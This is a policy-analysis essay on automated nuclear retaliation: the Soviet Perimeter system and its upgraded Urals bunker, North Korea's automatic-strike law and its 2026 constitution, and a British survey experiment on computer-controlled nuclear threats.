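He also doubts that the officer makes much difference. He asks whether it matters, once the system has checked the conditions, if a red light prompts an operator to turn a key or the signal goes directly to the circuit. Yarynich thought it did matter. He called the bunker crew a "last layer of sanity" and believed they might refuse to launch, since retaliation would be pointless with half the world already destroyed. Hoffman, however, thought a well-drilled crew would naturally push the button.

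If the crew had an even chance of refusing, an attacker would face at most a 50% chance of retaliation through this route, which is far more than enough to deter anyone who values his country's survival. The chance of refusal that Yarynich hoped for would therefore weaken deterrence only slightly. But if Hoffman is right, the main human decision comes earlier, when the supreme commander decides whether to authorise retaliation without him.

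### The American command rockets

The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System, introduced in 1963, used small Blue Scout rockets and later modified Minuteman II missiles. Each carried a transmitter that would broadcast a coded launch order from the edge of space. The War Zone stresses that a person had to decide to use the system, and supposes that backup equipment could have launched the missiles if their crews were dead. President George H. W. Bush's 1991 decision to reduce nuclear alerts led to the system's retirement.

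Both systems automated the task of carrying an order to the missiles after other communications had failed. From 1967 the United States also had airborne command posts that could launch land-based missiles by radio, and their successors still can. Missile crews today have to respond to a prompt from their equipment every six hours. If nobody responds, the missiles begin monitoring for a launch command from an aircraft, but they do not launch without a valid code.

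American and Soviet planners had therefore found similar solutions to the threat of a decapitation strike. Perimeter was unusual because it combined command rockets with nuclear-explosion sensors and a formal test for the loss of the leadership.

### Waiting out a doubtful warning

The main argument that Perimeter made war less likely is that it reduced the pressure on Soviet leaders to launch on warning. A leader who fears that an attack will destroy his means of retaliation has a strong reason to launch before he knows whether the warning is real. If he knows that his forces can retaliate later, he can wait to find out.

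Podvig published evidence that the Soviet Union planned to wait. Gennady Khromov, who had worked at the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s, wrote notes in a copy of the book that Podvig had edited, which presented launch on warning as a main Soviet option. As Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), Podvig's website, explains, Khromov distinguished three kinds of strike:

- *Vstrechnyy udar* is a launch before any enemy warhead has landed, which is what launch on warning normally means.
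- *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* is a launch during an attack, after the first warheads have exploded.
- *Otvetnyy udar* is retaliation after the country has ridden out the attack.

Khromov wrote that retaliation after absorbing the attack was the main option, because it made fewer demands on the forces and gave leaders more time. He told Podvig that the Soviet Union had never relied on launch on warning. Launching during an attack became possible only after a large programme in the early 1980s, in which engineers hardened missiles such as the R-36M2 to fly through a mushroom cloud.

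Geography was one reason for this policy. The Soviet Union could not count on two kinds of sensor to detect an attack early enough for its leaders to decide before the first warheads landed. Perimeter's designers gave the leaders a smaller decision to make in those minutes, which was whether to issue a preliminary command. That command prepares a launch, but retaliation still requires confirmed explosions.

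The previous section's condition for launching on warning, p × B > (1 − p) × C, shows how much difference this can make. B, the benefit of launching before the missiles arrive, depends on how much of the ability to retaliate a leader would lose by waiting:

B = R × (chance of retaliating if he launches now − chance of retaliating if he waits)

R is the value the leader puts on retaliating. Let R be 500 and C, the harm of a mistaken war, be 1,000, and assume an immediate launch has a 95% chance of succeeding. If waiting would leave a 20% chance of retaliating, then B, the advantage of launching immediately when the attack is real, is 375, and the leader should launch once p, the chance that the attack is real, exceeds 73%. If Perimeter raises the chance of retaliating after waiting to 85%, B falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 95%. A leader who thought an attack 91% likely, like the most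 fearful one in the false-alarm table, would launch without Perimeter but wait with it.

These invented numbers leave out one motive for launching early, which is to destroy enemy missiles before they take off. Podvig thinks this mattered less in Moscow than in Washington. The argument also holds only if the leader wants to avoid starting a war by mistake.

Beudot, by contrast, writes that the Soviet Union relied on launch on warning until Perimeter allowed it to stop. Khromov's version is more convincing because he took part in the decisions, although it rests mainly on his memory and notes. If he was right, riding out an attack became the core policy in the early 1970s, more than a decade before Perimeter entered service, so Perimeter only made an existing policy easier to carry out.

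The historical record provides little further evidence of whether Perimeter affects leaders' decisions. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and officers brought President Boris Yeltsin the case used to communicate launch orders. Russia did not launch, but no public evidence shows that confidence in Perimeter influenced Yeltsin. Podvig considers the danger of the incident exaggerated because, in his view, nobody would have fired on a warning alone.

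It is also unclear whether Russia still plans to wait for an attack to land before retaliating. Podvig notes that Vladimir Putin once described a scenario that looked like launch on warning, though he sees no reason why the basic principles would have changed. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that Russia's last early-warning satellites stopped working in 2014. Russia has since launched new ones, but it could lose those too, so it has good reason to want a way to retaliate without them.

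### Sensor errors, lost communications and secrecy

Perimeter's detection task is easier than that of early-warning satellites because few events other than a nuclear explosion shake the ground, give off light and radiation, and raise the air pressure all at once. A false reading also cannot satisfy the launch conditions while the leaders are still in contact.

However, the safeguards may fail together. Suppose a leader has authorised retaliation and, during the crisis, there is a 0.1% chance of a mistaken or misleading sign of nuclear attack and a 1% chance of losing contact with him. If these events are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100,000. But a single accidental explosion near Moscow could set off the sensors and cut communication lines. If an event that triggers the sensors has a 50% chance of breaking contact, the chance of both is 1 in 2,000, or 50 times higher.

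The sensors also cannot identify who caused an explosion. Beudot lists an accidental launch, an unauthorised American launch and an attack by China among the possibilities that worried Soviet leaders. In any of these cases, the bunker crew might have confirmed that a bomb had exploded without knowing which country was responsible or whether its government had ordered the attack. Podvig thinks the command system could probably absorb a small accidental strike without retaliating. This is plausible if the leaders survive, but much less certain if they do not.

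Bombing or a cyberattack in a conventional war could cause similar confusion by cutting communications while the leaders were still alive. The timer plan would then have led to a launch because the leaders could not send a stop order. In the arrangement Podvig describes, the officers also need evidence of nuclear explosions before launching, and they can try other ways to reach their superiors.

One incident suggests that officers can catch such mistakes. Podvig cites Yarynich's account of a preliminary command that the Rocket Forces issued in error. Only one missile division followed the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the mistake. But those officers were not under attack, and some could check with headquarters. A crew that had lost contact with Moscow and just recorded nuclear explosions would have much more reason to believe the order.

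Perimeter can also create pressure to act early. The reserve posts can launch only if three conditions are met, and one is the supreme commander's authorisation. If an attack kills him before he gives it, they cannot launch. In a crisis he may therefore authorise them before there is any warning of missiles. This is less dangerous than launching, and he can reverse it while communications last, but it leaves only two conditions to prevent a launch on a false alarm.

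The Soviet government did not announce the system, which reduced its value as a deterrent. American leaders who did not know about it could still have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), a commentary from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, took its title from *Dr. Strangelove* after Wired magazine publicized Perimeter. The objection to secrecy is weaker for Perimeter than for the film's doomsday machine, because Perimeter could reassure the leaders who knew about it even if nobody else did. The commander of Russia's missile forces publicly confirmed Perimeter's existence in 2011, after it had been in service for 26 years.

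### The building work at Object 1335

In September 2026, journalists from the Danish outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, an independent Russian investigative group, reported on a large building project inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a granite mountain in the Urals. The site, known as Object 1335 or Grot, is a reserve command post for Russia's land-based missiles. The evidence came from more than two million military procurement documents that the journalists collected from a public database in 2024 (Danwatch, *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system*, 2026).

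The defence ministry placed thousands of orders for the site between 2018 and 2024, including enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) adds that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and that in 2019 the military bought refrigeration equipment with a total capacity of about 5 megawatts. The journalists suggest the equipment could remove heat from communications and computing equipment that runs continuously. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. Satellite images show a new road and large heaps of excavated rock.

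None of this identifies what the bunker is for, so the journalists also relied on Russian military publications, which The Insider summarises. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who had worked on the upgrade, wrote that Perimeter's automation system at the site was going on experimental duty. Another officer wrote in 2025 that the site had entered full combat duty in 2023. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". Danwatch concluded that Russia had reactivated a dormant doomsday system.

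Podvig agrees that Russia completed a major upgrade, but he argues that this did not reactivate the system, because it was never switched off, and that nothing in the evidence suggests a change in how Russia would decide to launch. The Dossier Center found a poster on the history of the military unit at the site. It dates the start of construction to 1982 and describes the work as continuing "to the present day". Object 1335 is also only one of several reserve command posts, which include aircraft, so a period of inactivity inside the mountain would not mean that Perimeter had stopped working.

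The reports of combat duty in 2023 fit Podvig's account if they refer to new equipment at an existing post. Khalin's remark about an automatic strike is harder to dismiss, because he helped with the upgrade. Podvig answers that the capability is old and that Khalin described both an automatic mode and a mode with an operator. His reading is reasonable, but neither side has evidence of which mode Russia would use in a crisis, and the orders for steel and cable do not show this.

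A general fear of more accurate American weapons fits the project's dates better than the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran, which Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar whom Esina quotes, connects with the work. The United States dropped those bombs in June 2025, seven years after the main purchases began. Podvig regards a well-protected command post as a normal part of any nuclear force.

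Some analysts think the public tenders were a deliberate signal to the West, according to Inshe TV's Ukrainian report *What Is Putin's "Dead Hand"* (2026). The report also notes that Putin spoke in November 2020 about an "absolutely protected" command post for the nuclear forces. His speech was clearly a message to other governments. The tenders are weaker evidence of signalling, since Danwatch found that the Russian authorities had repeatedly tried to restrict access to the database.

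If the new bunker makes Russia's ability to retaliate more likely to survive an attack, and Russian leaders trust the bunker, they have more reason to wait out a doubtful warning. Podvig is more worried about automation in assessing warnings and issuing the preliminary command. Machines already do much of that work, and the officers who review it are susceptible to automation bias.

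## North Korea's rule of automatic nuclear retaliation

In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law that requires an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. North Korea published this rule but has not shown that it has the equipment or detailed orders to carry it out. The Soviet Union, by contrast, built its Perimeter system and kept it secret. The text of North Korea's constitution does not support press reports from May 2026 that the rule had become part of it.

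### The wording of the 2022 law

The first of the three clauses in Article 3 of the law puts the nuclear forces under the "monolithic command" of the president of State Affairs, Kim Jong Un, and gives him "all decisive powers concerning nuclear weapons", in the English version quoted in TASS's *North Korea legally seals its nuclear status*. The second creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make and carry out decisions about nuclear weapons.

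The third clause applies when a hostile attack endangers "the command and control system over the state nuclear forces". A nuclear strike to destroy the hostile forces then "shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to the official translation in Lincoln Daily News' *Analysis-Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*. The strike follows an "operation plan decided in advance" (also quoted in Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

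The provision that gives Kim every nuclear decision is consistent with the one that orders a strike without him if he makes the plan himself, choosing the targets and conditions while he is alive and leaving other people or equipment to carry out his choice. Unlike a British letter of last resort, his rule is public and allows only one response.

The trigger is much broader than Kim's death. Bombs that wrecked his communications would endanger the command system even if he survived, and Article 3 does not say who decides when the danger is great enough. The law separately lists when North Korea may use nuclear weapons. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* explains that the list includes an actual or imminent attack on the nuclear command body and an operational need to seize the initiative in a war. A conventional attack on the leadership is enough. These provisions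 allow Kim to strike first if he expects a decapitation attack, while Article 3 requires a nuclear strike if the attack comes before he acts.

### What the 2026 constitution contains

North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, revised the constitution in March 2026, and South Korea's unification ministry released a text in May. Within days, The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* (2026) reported that the constitution now required the military to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim. Financial Express' *What is North Korea's new Constitution amendment on 'automatic' nuclear response*, relaying a Telegraph story, added that South Korea's intelligence agency had briefed officials on the change. But the passage that the Financial Express article quotes as proof is the 2022 wording of Article 3 of North Korea's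 nuclear law.

Article 89 of the constitution covers nuclear command. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) gives a translation of the new article beside the 2023 text. Under the new article, the chairman of the State Affairs Commission (another English name for Kim's post) commands the nuclear forces and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The institute's commentary uses "should delegate", but the Korean sentence, quoted in Yonhap's report in the Segye Ilbo, only permits delegation.

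Article 89 does not provide for an automatic launch and names no event that would trigger one. North Korea published the full constitution on its Naenara website in November 2026, its first release of the revised text according to Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* found the same provisions on command and delegation in the published text. That article and The Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026) noted differences from the May version only on the Cabinet and the election of lay judges. Neither newspaper reports a provision for an automatic strike anywhere in the document.

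The misunderstanding may have begun with the intelligence agency's briefing on 7 May. According to Yonhap, the two lawmakers briefing reporters on it disagreed about the delegation clause. Lee Sungkwon said the clause provided a basis for passing command to a provisional successor if Kim were incapacitated. Park Sunwon corrected him, saying that the agency had not told them this and that the constitution contained nothing of the kind. The agency had only guessed that a successor would respond, or that the country would find some other way to do so. Its director said that nobody yet knew who belonged to the command organisation.

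The law and the constitution would work differently if an attack killed Kim. The law orders a strike under his existing plan. Article 89 of the constitution lets other people make the decision only if Kim delegated it to them before he died. Kwon (2026), in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, quotes Park Won-gon, a South Korean specialist who thinks the new framework could let a response proceed automatically when Kim is unable to decide. Under Article 89, this could happen only if Kim had already delegated the authority.

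The Institute for the Study of War regards the article as North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. 38 North, an American website that specialises in North Korea, judges in a *Quick Take* (2026) that the article very probably publicises years-old wartime plans. Both can be right, since North Korea may be announcing an old plan for the first time. No report suggests that North Korea has repealed the 2022 law, so the automatic rule presumably still stands.

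### What "automatically" could mean

Taken most literally, the clause describes a machine that detects an attack and launches the weapons. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defence analyst, argues in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that it describes something like Perimeter, and that North Korea will probably try to build such a system in the long term. He also describes the country's early warning as weak, and North Korea has no known early-warning satellites. Many of its missiles are on mobile launchers that crews have to move and prepare, so even if a machine sent the order to fire, people would probably still have to carry it out.

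Little is publicly known about North Korea's nuclear command equipment. In an older study for the Nautilus Institute, Cheon found that it was clear who had final authority, but many questions about the technical system remained open. State media have since named a nuclear management system called Haekbangasoe, or "nuclear trigger". In April 2024 they described a drill in which rocket units practised a nuclear counterattack under this system, but they did not explain how it works. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, sees evidence in such exercises that the forces have become skilled at authenticating orders and handling weapons. A force needs these skills when people carry out the launch.

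"Automatically" may therefore mean that officers carry out standing orders without asking anyone. Shortly after North Korea passed the law, 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) compared five ways Kim could ensure that his forces retaliated without him.

| Arrangement | What Kim does | Who acts if he dies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Prepares a fixed order and sends it to commanders when he fears an attack | Commanders, who follow the plan | A surprise attack may kill him before he sends it |
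| Devolution | Names a line of succession | A successor, who makes his own decision | The successor may hold fire to save himself, or become a rival |
| Delegation | Orders a strike and leaves the details to the military | Commanders, if he has already given the order | He may give the order too early or too late |
| Pre-delegation | Authorises launches under stated conditions | Officers, who judge whether the conditions hold | Officers may misjudge, and Kim's authority suffers |
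| Hybrid | Shares authority over short-range weapons only | Selected units | Long-range weapons still depend on Kim |

38 North thought the law came closest to the automatic arrangement. In its view, the order would launch the available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets without review by surviving leaders. Ankit Panda, an American nuclear analyst, suggested instead that a senior official might have authority to order strikes if Kim died, according to The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. Lee thought that reading delegation or pre-delegation into the clause went too far. The constitution has since made Panda's view more plausible, although it mentions an organisation rather than an individual.

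Even automatic retaliation may depend on several groups of people. 38 North suggests that Kim could keep warheads and missiles in separate places under separate chains of command, to prevent anyone from using them without him. In a crisis, he would order his forces to assemble the weapons and disperse them. If an attack killed him before he gave that order, the officers with the missiles might be unable to carry out a standing order to fire because they would have no warheads.

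The rule could also be a bluff, and Kim has reasons to prefer one. A bluff deters for as long as enemies believe it, and he would not have to trust his generals with the power to launch. Outsiders would struggle to expose it in such a closed country. But plans for wartime command are ordinary military practice, and the reported drills suggest that the forces rehearse some kind of plan. Standing orders that might not be carried out seem more likely than either a complete bluff or a working system like the Soviet Dead Hand.

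### How the rule protects Kim

If only Kim can order a launch, an enemy may be able to prevent one by killing him. The rule is meant to remove this incentive by making his death trigger a nuclear strike on the attackers. It suits a ruler who, like the tyrant with the bunker in the earlier table, values his own life and regime more than his population.

The numbers in this example and those below are invented. Suppose that after a decapitation strike the order to retaliate has a 50% chance of reaching the forces, the officers have a 50% chance of obeying, and a surviving weapon has a 40% chance of reaching a city. The chance of successful retaliation, q, is then 10%. If the United States and South Korea would gain 50 by removing Kim and lose 1,000 in the retaliation, any chance above 5% is enough to deter them. A rule that would probably fail can still protect Kim in peacetime.

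In a crisis, a rule this unreliable protects him much less, because the allies may expect him to launch even if they don't strike. Suppose their loss from a North Korean first strike, W, is also 1,000. Under the condition in the first section, r × W > q × L − G, a decapitation strike looks better to them than waiting if they think the chance of a North Korean attack, r, is above 5%. If better communications and more obedient officers raised q to 60%, that threshold would rise to 55%.

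The officers' obedience is hard to predict. Andrei Lankov, a historian of Korea quoted by Financial Express, expects them to follow an order to retaliate because they regard any foreign attack as a threat to their existence. But a general who survives the first strike might expect a nuclear launch to provoke a second strike that kills him. Like the successor in the devolution model, he can no longer protect Kim and may want to save himself.

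Kim could make obedience more likely by choosing fanatical officers, giving them the weapons in advance and training them to fire without confirmation. Each step would also make the officers more dangerous to him. 38 North notes that he has replaced senior military leaders much more often than his father and grandfather did, which suggests that his trust in them is limited. Delegating launch authority in advance also implies that someone else is fit to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, which is awkward in a system built on one man's authority. An automated launch system would avoid these political problems if North Korea could build a reliable one.

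### Ordinary bombing and lost communications

In a conventional war, the United States and South Korea would have good military reasons to bomb North Korean radars, headquarters and communication lines. As with Perimeter, officers who lost contact with their leader might mistake such attacks for a decapitation strike.

Suppose that on a given day of such a war there is a 2% chance that an attack kills Kim, which always cuts contact with him. On other days, contact fails 20% of the time for less serious reasons. In 1,000 such days, attacks on Kim would cause 20 of about 216 losses of contact, so the chance that Kim was dead when an officer lost contact would be about 9%. A careful officer would therefore wait and try another line.

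The law requires the officer to launch a nuclear strike if the command system is in danger, and bombing that has cut off headquarters plainly meets that condition whether or not Kim is alive. An officer could assess the situation correctly, obey the law exactly and start a nuclear war that Kim did not want. Weak sensors make this worse, since the officer may have no independent way to learn what has happened in Pyongyang.

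The vagueness is also meant to deter. According to *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes* (2022), Chad O'Carroll, founder of the news site NK News, thought the law was meant to make American and South Korean planners hesitate over a much wider range of actions. If nobody knows how much damage to the command system would trigger a strike, even limited bombing becomes risky. Other analysts in the article warned that giving launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

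38 North also points out that if Kim suspects the automatic plan would fail in wartime, he has a reason to use his weapons before he loses them. A plan he trusted could make him more patient, as Perimeter may have done for Soviet leaders, but it could also make him bolder. The Institute for the Study of War warns that North Korea might attempt more provocations if it thought its enemies could no longer threaten to destroy all its nuclear forces. A plan Kim trusted would thus make a nuclear crisis somewhat safer for the allies, but they might face more crises.

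### The killing of Iran's supreme leader

The United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials in strikes that began on 28 February 2026, about three weeks before the North Korean parliament met. Many reports gave these strikes as the motive for the constitutional change. "Iran was the wake-up call," Lankov told The Telegraph. In *North Korea's constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Bulin also cites the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January as a motive.

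North Korea adopted the automatic rule more than three years before the Iran war, while a new South Korean government was putting more emphasis on plans to strike the North's leaders. Article 89, the delegation clause, may also be older than the war. 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026) explains that the released constitution incorporates three rounds of amendments since September 2023, so the clause may come from an earlier round. The strikes on Iran probably strengthened an existing fear and gave Kim a reason to publicise his response.

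Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, notes that on the first day of the Iran war the United States hit roughly 1,000 targets and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties, with unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. The two countries killed many of them, but the structure of government survived. Bennett doubts that intelligence on North Korea's leaders will ever be as good. Lankov, by contrast, thinks that removing North Korea's leaders at the start of a conflict would probably be decisive.

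The survival of a government after his death would be little comfort to Kim, but it could matter a great deal to his officers. If they expect the state to outlast him, they have positions and families to protect, which nuclear retaliation would put at risk. They have less reason to hold fire if they expect the enemy to destroy the whole regime. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its experience cannot show what North Korean officers would do.

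### American and South Korean responses

The allies' main response is to threaten to end Kim's regime if North Korea launches any nuclear attack. This is American policy, and South Korea's military repeated the warning in 2023, as The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Specifies 'Nuclear Force' in Constitution* reports. The threat is suited to deterring a leader who values his rule, but Bennett's account of Iran casts doubt on whether the allies could carry it out by hunting down leaders.

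South Korea also has three conventional programmes. Kill Chain would strike North Korean missiles before launch, a missile-defence network would intercept any that were launched, and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation would attack the leadership. Lee thinks the automatic clause is a direct response to the threat against the leadership. The clause does less to counter missile defence, which lowers the chance that retaliation succeeds no matter who orders it.

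The allies' plans to kill North Korea's leaders can work against their purpose. A threat to kill Kim if he uses nuclear weapons gives him a reason not to use them, but a plan to kill him at the start of any war gives him a reason to use them early and to arrange for their launch even if he is killed. He cannot easily tell which the allies intend, because both would use the same missiles and intelligence. Promises to spare him unless he uses nuclear weapons would reduce the danger if he believed them, but he has less reason to believe them after the strikes on Iran.

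Han estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 nuclear weapons and can produce material for 7 to 18 more each year. He calls for a larger change that combines nuclear sharing between the United States and South Korea, new defence technology and broader diplomacy. North Korea aims missiles at the United States to discourage it from defending South Korea, and nuclear sharing could make American retaliation more believable. But if sharing involved basing American weapons in South Korea, those bases could become targets for a first strike, as Ellsberg had warned about unprotected missiles in Europe.

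Diplomacy has made little progress. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, rejects unification by force or absorption, and in August 2026 he called for talks on a "peace regime" to replace the 1953 armistice. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that Kim had already declared in February that the North had no business dealing with the South. The Institute for the Study of War considers it highly unlikely that Kim will discuss giving up his weapons.

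The allies could also promise to spare North Korean officers who held fire after Kim's death and threaten to pursue those who launched. The officers would need to hear this offer beforehand and believe it, which would be difficult because North Korea tightly controls outside information. Some might also fear punishment from their own side more. But even a modest chance that officers would accept gives the allies some influence over retaliation after his death, which they would not have if a machine controlled the launch.

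## A survey experiment on automated nuclear threats

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, and North Korea passed its law on automatic retaliation, to ensure retaliation if their leaders were attacked. A government could also use automation for aggression. It could invade a neighbour, for example, and set its nuclear missiles to launch if anyone came to help. No government has openly tried this, so Schwartz and Horowitz studied the idea in three survey experiments in Britain, two on the public and one on Members of Parliament (MPs). They published the results in the journal *International Organization* in January 2026. In two of the three experiments, participants were clearly more willing to back down when a computer controlled the Russian weapons than when Vladimir Putin did. But the MPs who took part did not, on average, think the computer was any more likely to launch than Putin.

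### Why a machine might help an aggressor

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear threats are useful for coercion beyond protecting a state's own territory. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, two leading sceptics, concluded from statistics and case studies that nuclear blackmail fails because the threats are not believable. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the result, but India fought back and recovered most of the ground.

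A leader can make such a threat more believable by publicly staking his reputation on it, putting his forces on high alert or giving officers the authority to launch. But a person still has to choose to fire, and may decide not to. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer can remove much of that doubt because the fact that a launch would be suicidal would not stop it, much as a driver in a game of chicken can remove doubt about whether he will swerve by disabling his steering.

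In the notation of the earlier sections, the machine raises q, the other side's estimate of the chance of a nuclear launch. Most people would expect a country to retaliate after a full nuclear attack even without a machine, so q is already high and the machine can add little. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small neighbour has a much lower q to begin with. Automation can therefore raise q most for the threats that make the least sense to carry out.

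Schwartz and Horowitz registered six predictions before running the experiments. Compared with a threat under human control, an automated threat would make people:

- think nuclear use more likely if their side crossed the line;
- more willing to back down;
- feel more threatened by the aggressor;
- more supportive of military spending;
- less supportive of nuclear disarmament;
- more afraid of an accidental launch.

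### The scenario

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Britain also leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon against military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

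In the first experiment, half the respondents then read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. They were told that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin, and that the system was switched on. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order.

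Respondents then estimated the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They used a seven-point scale to rate their support for Britain joining NATO in missile or air strikes that would cross the line. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO held back. Other questions covered fear of Russia, military spending and the abolition of Britain's nuclear arsenal.

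The threat could count as deterrence, since NATO has not yet attacked, or as an attempt to make NATO go back on a promise. Threats of the second kind tend to fail more often, partly because the target would have to give in publicly.

The two versions differ in more than who decides to launch. The automated one includes a second public announcement, and deploying aircraft is enough to trigger the machine, whereas Putin's basic threat concerns their use. Either detail could make a launch seem more likely. The sentence about Putin's final decision also reminds readers that he could still change his mind, which may weaken the threat under human control.

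### Results among the public

The first study recruited 800 British citizens online in September 2023, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line was also higher, at 20% compared with 10.9%. Still, between 42% and 47% of respondents supported crossing the line.

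In the second study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, partly because a real system might let leaders override it. Automation again made nuclear use seem more likely, so the effect does not depend on those sentences. The difference in willingness to back down was in the expected direction but no longer statistically significant.

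Both public samples thought that automation made an accidental launch more likely, by over 13 percentage points in the first study. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier draft of the study, mentions one precedent for this fear, a Soviet computer program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their suspicions, and its biased output contributed to the war scare of 1983.

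Contrary to three of the predictions, automation did not make the public significantly more afraid of Russia, more willing to pay for defence or more opposed to disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz think that attitudes changed little because any open nuclear threat already made respondents fearful and less supportive of disarmament. The draft supports this explanation. Its respondents first read a version in which Putin warned NATO not to attack but did not mention nuclear weapons. Compared with that warning, open nuclear threats did increase fear of Russia and support for military spending, and reduced support for disarmament. Automating a nuclear threat would therefore add little to the political backlash an aggressor faces for making one.

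### Results among Members of Parliament

The third study surveyed 117 MPs in October 2024 through the polling company YouGov. The sample's party balance was close to that of the House of Commons, with Labour members making up 67% of the sample and 61% of the House. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Both versions used the softer wording of the second study. The table compares the results.

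| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of people** | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| **Threats compared** | Between two groups | Between two groups | By the same people |
| **Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line?** | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| **Did it make people more willing to back down?** | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
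| **Did it increase the expected risk of an accident?** | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The MPs' support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower under automation. That is only ten or eleven people in a sample of 117, and the other two outcomes showed no clear difference. If automation had no effect on MPs and the three outcomes were independent, there would be about a 6% chance of at least one result this strong. The finding is suggestive, and a second sample of politicians would be very useful.

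The size of automation's effect also depends on the measure. An automated nuclear threat reduced MPs' support for crossing the line by 13.3 points compared with Putin's vague warning, and about two-thirds of that drop came from automation. On the full seven-point scale, only about a third of the change came from automation, and the rest came from making the nuclear threat explicit.

The public in the second study read the same softer wording as the MPs and found the automated threat more believable, so the wording cannot explain why the MPs did not. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public, though they add that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert. MPs may also trust a government to test such a system properly, which would explain why they did not expect more accidents.

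### Backing down without believing the threat more

It is odd that MPs gave way more often to a threat they thought no more likely to be carried out. The accident estimates make it odder. If Russia might use nuclear weapons by mistake even when NATO holds back, then holding back does not make Britain safe. Let s be that chance of a mistaken launch. NATO should be deterred only if

(q − s) × L > G

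where G is what it would gain by defending Estonia and L is the loss from a nuclear attack. Under human control, the MPs' average answers put q at 38.5% and s at 26.3%, so crossing the line added about 12 points of risk. Under automation, it added about 11. On these figures, automation should have made MPs very slightly more willing to intervene.

The same problem appears in the first public study, where automation raised q and s by similar amounts. Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of accidents might encourage a target to back down. That would make sense if backing down ended the crisis and Russia then switched the machine off. If the machine stayed on, Britain would face about the same risk of an accident after backing down.

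One explanation they offer for the MPs' answers is that an MP might give the same best guess for both threats but feel less sure of it when the decision is made by an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with. This should make no difference in the condition above, because someone who thinks the chance of a launch is equally likely to be 10% or 68% has the same average estimate as someone who is confident that it is 39%. But people often dislike unknown odds in themselves. Ellsberg, whose work on first strikes appeared earlier, described this preference in 1961, and it may have affected the MPs.

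Their other explanation is that a government that abandoned Estonia would have to justify this to voters, and might find it easier to blame an unprecedented machine than another threat from Putin. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test either. In the first public study, Schwartz and Horowitz estimate that belief in the threat explained a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down, so other factors probably contributed there too.

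### From survey answers to decisions

Public opinion can affect what leaders are willing to do, although governments do not decide on war by polling the public. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees. Public support made them more willing to endorse the first use of nuclear weapons against a country that had none. It also made nuclear threats by other countries seem more credible to them.

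The draft also cites Joshua Kertzer's analysis of 162 pairs of experiments on elites and the public. In over 98% of the pairs, both groups reacted in the same direction. This is a reason to take public samples seriously, but in the draft's own experiment the MPs and the public differed on the main question of credibility, so one group can't safely be substituted for the other.

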